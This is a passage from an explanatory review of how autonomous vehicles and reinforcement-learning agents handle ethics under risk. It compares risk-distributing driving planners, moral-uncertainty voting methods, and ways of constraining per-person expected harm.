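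The researchers compared their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In actual crashes, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under their planner and the selfish one, though there were too few crashes for a strong comparison. The simulated road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the researchers did not test the responsibility principle.

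The planner records who bears a risk and, to some extent, who caused it. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot determine whether a pedestrian ran into the road out of carelessness or to escape an attacker. They also leave society to decide the maximum acceptable risk. That limit applies to each manoeuvre separately, so it does not restrict the total risk that a cyclist on a busy road accumulates over a year.

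### Risk as other people see it

Risk also depends on what each person knows. A driver may have no idea that a car is about to cut in from the blind spot, even if the car's own sensors show plenty of room. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise earlier planners, including the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. (They also accuse that planner of ignoring differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side, which seems unfair, since its harm formula depends on mass and on whether the person is in a vehicle.)

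Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner calculates two risks for each encounter. The first reflects the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the second reflects that person's uncertainty about the car. The planner can minimise the first (egoistic), the second (altruistic) or the average of both (collective). They tested all three options in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merged and 65 from recordings of an American highway.

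Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. Altruistic planning led to the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger without making other people consistently safer. With collective planning, the car's behaviour also depended on how well other drivers could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could predict them well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

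These results show that a small sacrifice by the car can protect other people, at least if the risk estimates are right. But there are no good models yet of how other road users predict what a self-driving car will do, so the researchers set the level of uncertainty by hand. The other vehicles again did not react to the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as the expected severity of a collision, which is again a plain average, so a 1% chance of the worst possible harm counts the same as a 10% chance of a harm one tenth as bad. Geisslinger and colleagues give priority to the worst possible harm, which would distinguish these two cases. Collective planning also adds up risks without considering how evenly they are spread. If the car could move risk from five cyclists to one without changing the total, both options would score the same.

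### Variance between people

Once a crash is unavoidable, the car can only influence who gets hurt and how badly. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, propose rules for this situation. They deny that a machine can make moral judgements at all, so in their view people have to choose the rule and the car merely follows it. Every road user has a claim to safety, and the designer can give some claims more weight, for example those of people who are especially vulnerable. This weight can even depend on age or gender, which Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude. For each possible manoeuvre, the car calculates every person's expected harm and applies one of three rules:

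- **Contractarian:** make the largest expected harm as small as possible, while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold.
- **Utilitarian:** minimise the weighted sum of expected harms.
- **Egalitarian:** multiply each person's expected harm by a variance that measures inequality, and minimise the weighted sum.

The contractarian rule also requires the car to obey the traffic code and not to endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. For instance, the car could not swerve onto the pavement to avoid a collision. The rule comes closer than the other procedures to protecting the unwarned pedestrian for the right reason, because it depends on whether she chose to get involved as well as on how badly she would be hurt.

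The egalitarian rule uses variance differently from a mean-variance constraint. Its wording does not make clear whether the variance is across people or across manoeuvres, but only variance across people fits its stated aim of preventing extremely unequal harm. An agent that minimises the variance of the number of deaths prefers Ann's certain death to a separate coin toss for each of Ann and Bob. An agent that minimises variance across people would toss the coins, because the variance between their individual risks is 0 if both face a coin toss and 0.25 if Ann is certain to die.

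The formula has a flaw, however, because it multiplies variance by harm. Suppose one manoeuvre gives two people expected harms of 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 each. If variance is each person's squared distance from the average and the weights are equal, the first manoeuvre scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.024 and the second scores 0. The car defensibly picks the second. But a manoeuvre that gave both people an expected harm of 0.9 would also score 0, so the formula would rank it equal to the second. Adding a penalty for variance to the total harm would fix this, if the penalty were small enough to avoid levelling down.

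### Moral theories as voters

All these procedures require the designer to choose a moral theory or rank several. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a designer who is unsure which theory is right and gives each a probability, or credence. If the designer simply adds up the rewards under each theory, weighted by credence, the result depends on the arbitrary scale of each theory's rewards. A theory whose units are a million times smaller than another's has numbers a million times larger, so it determines almost every decision.

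They therefore choose actions by a vote. In their first method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes to cast during a run. This method often leads the programs to vote tactically. In a simple trolley problem, the agent can divert a runaway trolley from X people onto one person. Utilitarianism counts every death, while a theory of duties counts only deaths that the agent causes. Each program uses its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, whether X is 2 or 100. In a problem with a compromise option, the agent never chose it except occasionally by chance.

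The second method, variance voting, does not allow tactical voting. It rescales each theory's actual scores for the available actions so that every theory's scores have the same average variance. This is variance across actions, a third use of the term alongside variance across outcomes and across people.

Suppose that X is 2 in half of all runs and 10 in the other half. Diverting the trolley is then better by 1 or 9 under utilitarianism, and always worse by 1 under the theory of duties. The variance of the utilitarian scores is 0.25 when X is 2 and 20.25 when X is 10, so the average variance is 10.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.2. The standard deviation for the theory of duties is 0.5. After rescaling, the utilitarian vote for diverting the trolley is about 0.3 when X is 2 and 2.8 when X is 10, while the duty-based vote against it is always 2. With equal credences, the agent therefore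 diverts the trolley to save ten people but not to save two.

The drawback is that an option that neither theory favors can change the result. Suppose the agent could also press a button that kills hundreds of people, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the theory of duties. Adding this option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than the spread of the duty scores. The utilitarian vote for diverting the trolley to save ten people shrinks to about 0.06 and the vote against to about 0.22, so the agent now lets the ten people die. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiments, and note that Arrow's theorem, a general result about voting, rules out a perfect solution.

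Voting represents disagreement about values that a single reward would leave out, but it does not change how the agent treats chance. Each theory's score for an action is its expected total over the rest of the run, so a one in ten chance of breaking a duty counts a tenth as much as breaking it for certain. A utilitarian would treat a harm the same way. The trolley problems do not test whether this is a good way to handle duties, because the result of each choice is certain.

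### Ethics as an objective or a constraint

Most moral reinforcement learning is simpler than this. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the relevant papers from 605 search results (they give the final number as 62 in one place and 48 in another). They found that researchers usually treat ethics either as another reward to maximise alongside the main task or as a constraint that the agent must not violate. In one family of examples, an agent should put rubbish that blocks its way in a bin rather than throw it at other agents. In another, the agent plays a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong.

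Research in this area has grown steadily since 2020, but most papers do not name the moral theory behind their rewards or explain who decided what counts as ethical. Only four are classified under virtue ethics, which judges character instead of single actions and is harder to turn into code. Research groups rarely use the same test tasks, and they generally compare their agents with agents that ignore ethics. These comparisons can show that adding an ethical reward has an effect, but not that one moral approach works better than another.

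Vishwanath and colleagues also argue that some of the tasks have little to do with ethics in particular. An agent that learns to avoid a forbidden square is solving an ordinary safety problem, even if the designer gives the square a moral label. They think researchers should now accept that extra objectives and constraints can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to express ethics as objectives and constraints.

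The review sorts papers by learning method, moral theory, test task and several other features, but not by how they deal with chance. Kolker and colleagues describe some ways of dealing with it in their survey of related work. One method adjusts penalties, as well as rewards for praiseworthy actions, so that the agent learns to follow norms, and then maximises the expected total. Another maximises expected reward subject to a moral principle, and sometimes finds no acceptable policy. A few planners use no probabilities and assume either the best or the worst about what other agents will do.

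A constraint on expected harm therefore doesn't limit much of what the earlier risk measures were designed to control. If the limit for each pedestrian is an expected harm of 0.01 per trip, the robot may expose her to either a bruise that is certain to happen, with a harm of 0.01, or a 1% chance of a fatal injury, with a harm of 1. CVaR would distinguish the two cases, because her average harm in the worst 1% of trips is 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. The designer has to apply it to each person's harm separately instead of to the robot's return.
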